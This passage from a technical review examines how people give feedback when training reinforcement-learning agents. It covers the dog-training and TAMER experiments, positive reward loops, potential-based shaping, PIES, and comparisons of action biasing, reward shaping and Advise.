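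One objection is that the slider mixed physical rewards and punishments with expressions of approval and disapproval. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2019 with 80 more people. Half used a scale of physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a scale from scolding to praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

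When the researchers grouped the original 39 participants by their pattern of feedback, 15 fitted the simple rule of praising right moves and scolding wrong ones. Another 16 praised any move that ended on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to recognise path squares as a type of square.

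A dog that wants praise would do even better under this second pattern, since it can pace back and forth without ever being scolded. But the pattern would confuse a dog that took every "good" to mean "this is the best move here", because the trainer praises steps in both directions. The experiment is stronger evidence that people don't design incentives than that they label single actions.

### Whether trainers closed the trap

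A trainer who sees each dog make only one move cannot notice that praise is backfiring. In the last set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 540 people each train a learner that responded to them. Four of the six types of learner maximised reward, using different algorithms, and the other two used the feedback to infer which policy the trainer wanted. Training lasted ten game days, and each day ended when the learner reached its goal or had taken ten steps. The researchers promised trainers a bonus that depended on how well the learner did after training.

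Participants taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that inferred the policy. Reward-maximising learners tended to stay outside and keep collecting praise. In the first of the three experiments, reward-maximising learners that could plan ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because the planners were better at finding loops that earned reward.

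All six types of learner eventually learned the task from a simulated trainer that rewarded entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. People could have trained them the same way, but they did not reduce their praise more for the learners that were exploiting it. In the first experiment, they gave the planning learners slightly more praise.

The same thing happened when the learner never made a random move, which should have made the exploitation easier to see. It also happened when the researchers replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud onto a white carpet.

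Ho and colleagues conclude that people persist in using feedback as communication even when this fails. But some participants may not have worked out what was going wrong, especially as training lasted at most 100 steps. A dog pacing up and down outside the house could look confused, so more praise for steps towards the door would seem sensible. A trainer who was trying to provide incentives but misdiagnosed the problem might have behaved in much the same way.

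Praise may also act as a reward. Ho and colleagues note that some of the brain areas that respond to food and money also respond to praise, but they reply that a learner might first work out what the praise meant and only then value the action it referred to. Citing the theoretical paper *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), they suggest that people developed this way of using feedback because rewards and punishments are otherwise ambiguous. An animal punished by another often cannot tell why, which may explain why researchers have found so little teaching by punishment in other species.

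Some of the same researchers later studied punishment between people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed a message. This suggests that people don't think punishment works only by being unpleasant, though they could be wrong about how it works.

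### Silence, partial progress and mastery

The two readings also differ on what a trainer should do when there is nothing to correct, when the learner has partly learned the task, and when it has fully learned it.

| Situation | If feedback is a reward | If feedback is a message | What trainers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | It is worth zero, whoever the trainer is | Its meaning depends on the trainer's habits | Some rarely punished, while others usually responded to both right and wrong actions |
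| Partial progress | Praise must be small enough that repeating a step never pays | The trainer can praise any correct step freely | Most praised steps enough to make a circle profitable |
| Mastery | Some reward must continue, but loops must not pay | The trainer can stop | Praise faded but did not stop |

The evidence on what trainers mean by silence is the thinnest. Loftin and colleagues showed that an agent can learn from silence if it has a model of the trainer's habits, but silence can be informative even when the trainer doesn't intend it as a signal. A person who stays silent after mistakes because they dislike scolding dogs would leave the same record as one who uses silence to mean "wrong". The dog experiments add little evidence, because participants had to choose a response after every move. In the first one, only about a tenth of the responses were close to "doing nothing".

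Praise for partial progress is clearer evidence against interpreting feedback as reward, but it does not show what people mean instead. A trainer would praise a step towards the house whether the praise meant "correct" or, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' account of policy-dependent feedback, "better than before".

Ho and colleagues tested how people give feedback after a learner has mastered a task, using a dog that followed a script. In one experiment, 37 people trained the dog for eight days. It improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the next two and walked the full circle on the last. Feedback for the circle still averaged +0.67, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Participants had noticed the improvement, since their ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average.

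In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the circle. This time the circle earned +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People still praised the correct steps along the path that day, but less than at the start.

The longer experiment weakens the case against the reward reading, because the trap had nearly disappeared by the end. But a trainer who wanted to remove it could have done so much earlier by scolding harder in the garden or saving praise for the house. The continued praise is also hard to explain under the message reading, since a dog that has behaved perfectly for a week doesn't need to be told that it is right. People may have been encouraging the dog, as some of Sophie's trainers did with her.

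### How the learner shapes the feedback

The dog's environment had only nine squares, and Sophie's recipe, although longer, was still one fixed task that people taught in a single session. The learners were also simulated, so participants could only pretend to provide an incentive. Someone training a real dog with biscuits might pay more attention to what the dog will do to get them.

The bias towards praise also seems to depend on the setting. In the first dog experiment, participants judged every possible move by dogs they had never seen before, and their feedback averaged −0.03, so rewards and punishments almost balanced. Sophie's trainers worked with one character throughout, and about 70% of their rewards were positive. A designer who applied the same correction for generosity in both settings would misinterpret the feedback from at least one group.

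Trainers also adjust their feedback to the algorithm. Sophie's trainers gave fewer object rewards as the session went on because these rewards had no effect on the learner. Someone who saw only the last part of the session would have wrongly concluded that people had little interest in guiding Sophie. The feedback people give one learner is therefore an uncertain guide to what they would give another, even with the same task and trainers.

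Trainers do not always adapt in this way. Sophie's trainers stopped using a signal that had no effect, but the dog trainers kept giving praise even though it was having the wrong effect. Trainers may find it easier to notice that a learner is ignoring a signal than to work out that it has understood the signal differently from how they meant it.

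## Whether human rewards teach behaviour nobody wanted

The people who trained Ho and colleagues' cartoon dog unintentionally rewarded it for pacing up and down outside the house. Whether misplaced praise teaches this kind of unwanted behaviour depends partly on how much the designer makes the agent value later rewards and what the designer has happen when it reaches the goal.

### A loop that pays

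Suppose a robot is one step from its charging dock. The trainer gives it +1 for each move towards the dock and −0.5 for each move away, and reaching the dock ends the episode. If the robot docks, it earns 1 and nothing more. It could also back away and return, over and over, for rewards of −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on. This is worth

(γ − 0.5)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

Circling beats docking when γ² + γ is greater than 1.5, which happens once γ passes about 0.82.

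| γ | Docking | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

The trainer could make docking more rewarding than the loop by praising it more, but at γ = 0.99 this praise would have to be worth more than 24.6. Punishing each backward move as strongly as each forward move is praised would also be enough, because the agent gains from the loop only when the praise is stronger than the punishment.

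Most trainers give more praise than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game. Knox and Stone used the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns net positive reward, which Ho and colleagues called a "positive cycle".

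Earlier designers had mostly avoided such loops without identifying them, because they discounted future human reward heavily. Of the six earlier systems that Knox and Stone compared, only Pilarski's prosthetic arm had a discount factor above 0.9, and its time steps were so short that it still discounted reward heavily over time.

### What happened when agents looked further ahead

Knox and Stone first tested the effect of γ using feedback they already had. They took the feedback models of 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER, and had a new agent treat each model's predictions as its reward. The agent learned for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 values of γ.

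With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents with γ = 1 often drove well at first and then got worse as they learned to collect more reward. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

However, the 19 people had given this feedback to myopic agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore asked 42 paid online workers to train a robot live to find water in their 30-square grid. Each worker trained with a fixed discount factor, γ, and pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1.

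The researchers later named the algorithm VI-TAMER. It learns a feedback model as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and uses a map of the grid to plan ahead. For every square, it repeatedly computes

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where the maximum is over the available actions and s′ is the square each one leads to. The algorithm went through the whole grid about 40 times between moves, so the robot nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards it had received so far. If it failed, the likely cause was the goal of maximising those rewards, not slow learning.

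Training succeeded fully if the robot reached the water five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone's significance tests correspond to these counts:

| γ | Trainers | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The other seven people trained robots with γ = 0.99, and their results fit the same downward trend. The groups were small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006).

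The balance of praise and punishment suggests that loops kept some robots from reaching the water. At each γ, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than every robot that did. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

Some trainers seem to have adapted. With γ = 0, all of them gave mostly praise, while with γ = 0.99 or 1 most gave mostly punishment. One trainer reported that only the punishment key worked. They changed their feedback more than Ho and colleagues' dog trainers did, although trainers also have more to punish when a robot makes more mistakes. Half of those who gave mostly punishment still left a loop of behaviour with positive total reward.

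A designer could prevent positive loops by making every reward negative, so that the agent learns to end the episode quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every ending is a success. A robot that loses a point for each step could end the episode just as well by falling down the stairs.

### Letting the rewards continue after the goal

In the example, the robot has a reason to avoid docking because docking ends the praise. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), removed that reason by making the task *continuing*. When the robot reached the water, it reappeared at the start, and the rewards it earned from then on counted towards the value of its earlier moves.

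Suppose the charging robot reappears two steps from the dock each time it arrives. It can then earn +1 on every move by docking repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.1 for circling.

In a continuing task, adding the same amount c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because the value of every policy rises by c/(1 − γ). In a task that ends, policies that take longer collect more of the extra reward, so the best policy can change. Using a continuing task doesn't fix the problem of praise for the wrong moves, though. If the trainer gave +1 for backing away as well, circling would also be worth 10.

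In the new experiment, 107 people trained the robot in the same grid. Full success was much more common at high γ than before: 14 of 20 robots with γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 with γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 with γ = 1. Setting γ = 1 suits an endless task badly because the total reward can grow without limit. Success rates did not differ significantly among the settings below γ = 1, so looking further ahead no longer hurt, but it didn't clearly help during training either.

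The benefit appeared when Knox and Stone changed the task for the robots that had been fully successful. They first started each robot from each of ten squares off the best path. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten squares, and robots with lower γ did so less often. But the robots with higher γ may have done better because they visited more of these squares during training.

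The researchers then blocked the best path two squares from the water and gave the robots no further feedback. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. This is direct evidence that a learned reward can remain useful after the policy stops working, since some trainers had evidently taught the robot where the water was as well as which way to turn. But more than half of the robots with γ = 0.99 failed the test, and those that passed had an accurate map to plan with.

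Most real tasks have too many states to update them all between moves. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that planned only from the robot's current square, simulating paths of up to 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the median number of steps the robot took to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Squares near the robot received frequent updates and built up positive values, while squares that had received no updates stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to the squares with positive values. Q-learning and SARSA also concentrate their updates on states near the agent, so they may have the same problem.

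The grid used in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* also included a pit closer to the start than the water, and 59 people trained robots to avoid it. Full planning in a continuing task again worked best. But when reaching the water or the pit ended the episode, the limited planner succeeded more often than the full one (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the limited planner was worse at finding loops. Like the poor results of Ho and colleagues' planning learners, this result suggests that a better algorithm can make behaviour worse when the reward is wrong.

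Knox and Stone recommend either a myopic agent or a continuing task whenever a trainer might want to teach a goal. For current applications, they prefer the myopic agent.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers who wrote their own rewards had already met this problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which behaviour is optimal.

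As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For every move from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over T moves:

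[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign (a telescoping sum). In an endless task, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make this term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero.

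That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The theorem also works in the other direction: no other extra reward that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment.

For the charging robot, let the task reward be 1 for docking and zero otherwise. Suppose the designer sets the potential at 2 one step from the dock, 1 two steps away and 0 at the dock itself. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are:

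| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Towards the dock, from two steps away to one | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Away from the dock, from one step away to two | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Into the dock | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

From one step away, circling for ever is worth (−1.1 + 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.81) = −2. Docking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is better by 1, as it would be without the extra rewards. The −2 added for docking only cancels the credit for being close to the dock, though it looks like a punishment for success.

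Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, in Q-learning with a table of values, these extra rewards affect behaviour in the same way as starting every action value at Φ(s), if the agent chooses actions by a standard greedy or mostly greedy rule. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a head start without changing its goal. This fits Sutton and Barto's suggestion that knowledge about how to reach a goal belongs in the initial values.

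### Why praise doesn't fit the formula

With γ = 0.9, the trainer's +1 and −0.5 could come from a potential only if docking earned about 2.1, the value of circling, instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, docking would have to earn 24.6. With γ = 1, no potential fits, because the rewards around any loop would have to add up to zero, and these add up to 0.5. A trainer who wanted to give safe rewards would have to know γ and do the arithmetic.

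A potential function also rates states, while a trainer usually judges actions. In 2021, Okudo and Yamada avoided this mismatch by asking people to name intermediate states on the way to a goal and building a potential function from their answers. This is a practical way to use human knowledge, but it replaces feedback with a different kind of advice.

Changing standards are less of an obstacle. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during learning if the extra reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The agent uses a state's potential at the time it arrives, and uses the same value when it leaves, so the terms still cancel.

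In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues used this result to try to make any advice safe. In their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, the agent receives advice as an ordinary reward Rᴬ and learns a second set of action values from it, with the sign reversed. When this learning has finished, on average

Φ(s, a) = −Rᴬ(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = Rᴬ(s, a), so the extra reward has the potential-based form and equals the original advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero.

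Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this claim was wrong. The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions and so change their ranking. To undo this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. The 2015 argument added back the initial potential, which was zero, instead of the potential at the time of the decision.

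The conversion doesn't change the charging robot's rewards. The robot still receives the trainer's +1 and −0.5 on top of the task reward. With γ = 0.9, docking is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and circling is still worth 2.1, so the robot circles.

The 2015 experiments had not revealed the flaw because they tested only helpful advice. In one, an agent crossed a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves to the right or down. Behboudian and colleagues confirmed that this advice sped up learning. When they corrected the method by adding back the current Φ, the advice no longer changed which policy was best, but even good advice no longer sped up learning.

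### Letting advice fade out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the task reward altogether. The agent learns action values Q from the task reward and separate values Φ from the advice, this time without reversing the sign. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

PIES lowers the weight ξ on the advice from 1 to 0 during training, after which only the task reward matters. In experiments, PIES learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy when the advice was misleading.

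PIES resembles Knox and Stone's method of adding βĤ only when the agent chooses an action. But Ĥ predicts the feedback for one action, while Φ adds up future advice, so PIES can still fall into a loop early on. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the charging robot has learned accurate values for each action, assuming it makes the best moves afterwards. Under the task reward, docking is worth 1 and backing away is worth 0.81, because the robot can return and dock two moves later. Under the advice, docking is worth 1 and backing away is worth 2.1. The robot keeps backing away until ξ falls below about 0.17, and then it docks.

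The designer has to choose how fast ξ falls, ideally slowly for good advice and quickly for bad. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) replaced this guess with a test during training. In the simplest version, Lazy PIES, the agent follows either its own values or the advice in each episode, with equal probability. It permanently drops the advice once following the advice has a lower average return than following its own values.

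An ordinary algorithm for choosing between advice and the agent's own policy could follow mediocre advice for too long, because advice often earns more reward at first, while the policy is still poor. Lazy PIES keeps using the agent's policy in half of the episodes, so the policy has time to improve. But an unlucky episode can make Lazy PIES discard good advice. Two other versions reduce this risk by estimating how much reward each option could still earn. The researchers report that all three versions used good advice and recovered from bad advice in four tests, including the video game Pong.

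### What the theory covers

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of research up to August 2026, distinguishes rewards added to the task reward from rewards that replace it. The theorems of Ng and of Devlin and Kudenko apply directly only to added rewards. A replacement reward would need its own proof that it leads to the same best policy.

In the review, TAMER and Deep TAMER count as methods that replace the reward, while Advise and COACH form a separate group because they leave it unchanged. None of the reviewed methods that revise an added reward during training relies on live human feedback. The selection was not systematic, so methods that do may exist, but the theorem does not cover the best-known ways of learning from human judgements.

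Even for added rewards, the guarantee is easy to lose. A designer who wants potential-based rewards to fade has to include the shrinking weight w in the potential, which gives γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s), rather than multiply the whole reward by w. An agent that reuses stored experience can also break the cancellation if it uses the updated potential for the next state but the old one for the state it left.

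The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. In theory, adding a constant to every potential shouldn't matter in an endless task, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues had already found settings where potential-based shaping substantially harmed performance.

### When there is no task reward to protect

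These repairs address the objection fairly well when human feedback supplements a task reward. The designer can turn the feedback into a potential function or gradually reduce its influence, so that the task reward determines which policy is best.

Without a task reward, a potential-based signal can't teach the agent what to do. Suppose the charging robot receives only the extra rewards in the table above. From one step away, docking and circling are both worth −2. Every other policy has the same value, because the total is always −Φ(s₀), whatever the potential. The theorem guarantees that the extra reward can't affect which policy is best, but here the trainer's feedback is the only reward that could determine it.

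PIES also needs a task reward. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent has only the values it learned from that reward, and without the reward those values are all equal. Lazy PIES also compares returns measured by the task reward to determine whether to drop the advice, so it can't do that without one.

A designer who has only human judgements can use a low γ, make the task continuing or treat the judgements as information about the policy. Of the first two options, which treat the judgements as reward, a low γ has worked in more settings, but the trainer has to teach almost every step. A continuing task lets the agent learn something about the goal, but the successful tests with live trainers used small grids where the agent had a complete map.

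## Which route learns faster and tolerates more error

When a task has its own reward, researchers can compare the routes by giving several agents the same human feedback, having each agent use it differently, and measuring how much task reward each one earns. In most of these tests, agents that used feedback to choose actions learned faster than agents that added it to the reward. But the ranking depends on how reliable the feedback is and how much weight the designer gives it.

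### Eight uses of one feedback model

In 2010, Knox and Stone took two feedback models that people had trained in Mountain Car with TAMER, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. They froze each model and gave it to an agent that learned with SARSA and lost one point per time step until the car reached the top. The table ranks the eight ways they let the agent use the model's predictions, Ĥ, from best to worst over 500 attempts.

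| Where the feedback enters | What the agent does | Total task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Adds βĤ to its action values only when choosing (*action biasing*) | Best with both models |
| Choice of action | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with some probability, otherwise chooses for itself (*control sharing*) | Second best |
| Reward | Adds βĤ to the task reward (reward shaping) | Better than SARSA alone |
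| Action values | Adds βĤ to its values for choosing and for updating (*Q augmentation*) | Better than SARSA alone |
| Action values | Starts with values copied from Ĥ | Little or no gain |
| Reward | Turns Ĥ into a potential function | Small gain with the better model, least effect overall |
| Set of actions | Gains an extra action, "do what Ĥ prefers" | Clear gain with the better model, clear loss with the typical one |
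| Inputs to the value estimate | Receives Ĥ as an extra input | Worse than SARSA alone |

Action biasing and control sharing were also the only methods to earn more reward over the 500 attempts than an agent that simply followed the best trainer's model.

In the potential-based method, Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest predicted feedback for any action there. If the trainer approves of the best action equally in every state, say at 0.8, every potential is 0.8 and the extra reward is always zero. The method's weak result suggests that the feedback ranked the actions within a state but contained little information about which states were better. It is weaker evidence about potential functions that a designer builds from other knowledge.

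The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the entry point, because only some methods reduced the influence of feedback over time. Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping all reduced it by 2% after each attempt, leaving 13% of the original influence after 100 attempts. The four worst methods didn't reduce it. The comparison between action biasing and reward shaping is fairer, since both used the same rate.

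The agent's starting values mattered too. SARSA without feedback did best when all its values started at zero, which is optimistic in a task where even a good drive scores about −100. Nearly every method that used feedback did better when the values started at about −120. Suppose the trainer favours accelerating left, which is worth −100, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the values start at zero, one try lowers the value of that action to −10, below the untried actions. If they start at −120, the same try raises it to −118, above the untried actions.

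### A second task and the weight on advice

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four most successful methods and added a second task, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step. A method counted as fully successful only if it beat both SARSA alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at the end of it.

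Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully in both tasks. Q augmentation succeeded fully only in pole balancing, and even there it resulted in significantly less reward than the other two. Reward shaping made no significant difference in pole balancing, even with the best weight the researchers tried.

The 2010 rankings used the best of several weights for each method, but a designer may not be able to test a range of weights before the agent starts work. In 2012, Knox and Stone therefore also compared how each method performed at its worst weight, how wide its range of helpful weights was, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again ranked highest, and neither was clearly better than the other. Q augmentation came third and reward shaping last.

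They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the updates to the action values. Q augmentation affects both, which fits its middle ranking. Reward shaping can guide exploration only by first changing the action values, which then no longer measure the task reward alone.

Suppose a trainer wrongly prefers an action worth 5 to one worth 6, and the advice adds 2 to the worse action. An action-biasing agent compares 7 with 6 and chooses wrongly, but its stored value for the worse action stays at 5. If the designer removes the advice, an agent with accurate values for both actions switches immediately. With reward shaping, the stored value itself rises to 7. After the designer removes the advice, the agent has to take the worse action seven more times, at a learning rate of 0.1, before its stored value drops below 6.

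### Training while the agent learns

In these experiments, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) instead tested training while the agent was learning from that reward. Two of the researchers trained agents for ten attempts each, starting at the beginning or after 20 or 60 attempts of ordinary learning. They recorded 120 sessions, half with action biasing and half with reward shaping.

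Action biasing improved on SARSA at all three starting points. Reward shaping helped at first, but the agent's performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer left and took about another 100 attempts to recover. On average, action-biasing agents needed about 100 steps to reach the top, while reward-shaping agents needed 131 to 162, depending on the condition.

Knox and colleagues explain the difference by how far ahead each agent looks for human approval. Let Q_R be the value an agent has learned from the task reward, Ĥ₀ the predicted feedback for its next action, Ĥ₁ for the action after that, and so on. The two methods then rank actions by

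Reward shaping: Q_R + β(Ĥ₀ + γĤ₁ + γ²Ĥ₂ + …)

Action biasing: Q_R + βĤ₀

Action biasing therefore treats human feedback as a TAMER agent does, with a discount factor of zero, but keeps the usual discount factor for the task reward. In Mountain Car that factor was 1, so the reward-shaping agent gave future approval the same weight as immediate approval. The agent's updates took time to carry this approval back to earlier actions, which may be why the damage appeared only after the trainer had left.

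The weights were large enough to create the loops of positive reward that Knox and Stone found when human reward was the only reward. At the maximum reward-shaping weight of 10, if the agent predicted praise of 0.5 for a typical move, that move would earn −1 + 10 × 0.5 = 4 points, and the car would collect more reward by never reaching the top.

These sessions also suggest that action biasing tolerates some error. A few of the feedback models were so flawed that an agent following them alone would have circled forever from some starting positions. Action-biasing agents that used these models took 99 to 103 steps on average, compared with 98 to 104 for those with sound models, so the task reward evidently corrected the flaws. But both trainers were experts, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the feedback could get before action biasing failed.

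A trainer who can step in at any time also creates a problem for the weight, because a fixed schedule might have faded it out before the trainer arrives. The 2012 system instead raises the weight in situations that resemble those where the trainer has recently been active. Each feature of the situation has a trace e between 0 and 1 that grows during training and fades afterwards. If f is how strongly each feature is present now, the weight is

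β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose the trainer has recently judged situations with the first feature, so its trace is 0.9, while the trace of the second is 0.1. If the features have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 in the present situation, β is 0.74c. With the strengths reversed, β is 0.26c, and the agent relies more on its own values.

One of the researchers trained three agents in each condition with this system. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed SARSA, and their weakest result in pole balancing was nearly twice SARSA's reward. Three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, and the test did not include reward shaping. Knox and Stone warn that control sharing can make live training harder, because the agent switches abruptly between two policies and the trainer can't easily tell which behaviour to judge.

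### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Knox and Stone's methods all start by predicting the trainer's approval as a number. Griffith and colleagues compared three of them with Advise, which treats each judgement as a label and calculates how much to trust it. They tested the methods on a 5-by-5 *Pac-Man* board with two food pellets and one ghost, and a 4-by-4 version of *Frogger* with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated trainer supplied the labels, and each agent played 300 games.

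In the table, 0 means the agent earned as much total reward as an agent without feedback, and 1 means it earned the most it could have. The paper's own results table swaps the settings for rare and unreliable feedback, but its text and graphs confirm the settings given here.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: every action labelled, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
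| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Rare: 10% labelled, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moderate: 50% labelled, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Unreliable: every action labelled, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

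Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests. With moderate feedback in Pac-Man, action biasing scored 0.25 and Advise 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the labels too much weight, but that labels were frequent enough in this test for the extra weight to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

These results only partly support Knox and Stone's rule. Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight tests, but usually by less than 0.1. Control sharing affects the choice of action even more directly, yet it did worse than reward shaping in every test.

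Control sharing probably failed because it gave single labels too much influence. In these experiments, one label gave the feedback complete control over the agent's choice in that situation, and this control faded by 0.001 per time step. Knox and Stone's agents had followed a finished model built from a whole training session, which is much safer than following one label that may be wrong. Advise barely reacts to a single unreliable label. With four actions and a consistency of 55%, one "right" label raises an action's probability under the feedback policy only from 25% to 29%.

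The comparison gave Advise an advantage, because the researchers told it the trainer's true consistency in each test but tuned its rivals for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better with poor feedback. They also varied the size of the bonus in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points per label sped up learning with moderate feedback, but it made the agent much worse than one without feedback when only 55% of labels were correct.

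The scores for reward shaping in *Frogger* need similar caution. The researchers had to make each label worth one point, compared with 100 in *Pac-Man*, because the frog could get stuck in a loop if a label was worth more. Pac-Man also sometimes went back and forth between two squares, but the ghost eventually drove it away.

Griffith and colleagues then enlarged *Frogger* to 6 by 6 squares and four cars, which gave the trainer 33,360 situations to label. With the old settings, Advise still learned faster than the agent without feedback, while the three other methods had almost no effect. Those methods reduced the influence of feedback on a schedule suited to the smaller game, and the agent now needed far longer to learn. A designer could have slowed the schedule by hand, but Advise needed no adjustment because the trainer's consistency does not depend on the size of the game.

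### Tests with human trainers

The simulated trainer's errors were independent, and every label referred to the right action. Cederborg and colleagues therefore gave Advise the judgements of the 26 people who had watched recorded Pac-Man games. They measured the average score over 1,000 games of learning. Since Q-learning eventually mastered both boards without help, a higher average means faster learning.

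On the easier board, the agent averaged 426 points alone, 444 with labels from the simulated trainer and 462 with labels from people. The gain from human labels was larger on the harder board.

The trainers' instructions affected the results almost as much as the choice of trainer. Half of the participants judged the videos again after hearing that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. Their new labels were no more useful than the simulated trainer's, producing an average of 371 on the harder board, compared with 413 under the original instructions. The other half heard that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and their labels produced an average of 410.

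This is good evidence that policy shaping works despite ordinary people's mistakes, at least when they judge recordings that pause after each move. It doesn't show that policy shaping works better than reward shaping, because the researchers did not give the same labels to a reward-shaping agent.

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) did make that comparison. Ten volunteers each trained agents in five sessions of an hour or more, using the same small Pac-Man board and a pole-balancing task. They could slow the game down to respond, and the computer repeated their last advice when they stopped giving it. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing generally learned faster than reward shaping and Q augmentation. In pole balancing, all four did about equally well and only slightly better than an agent without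 advice. Yu and colleagues think the continuous movement made the volunteers' job harder and led to more errors.

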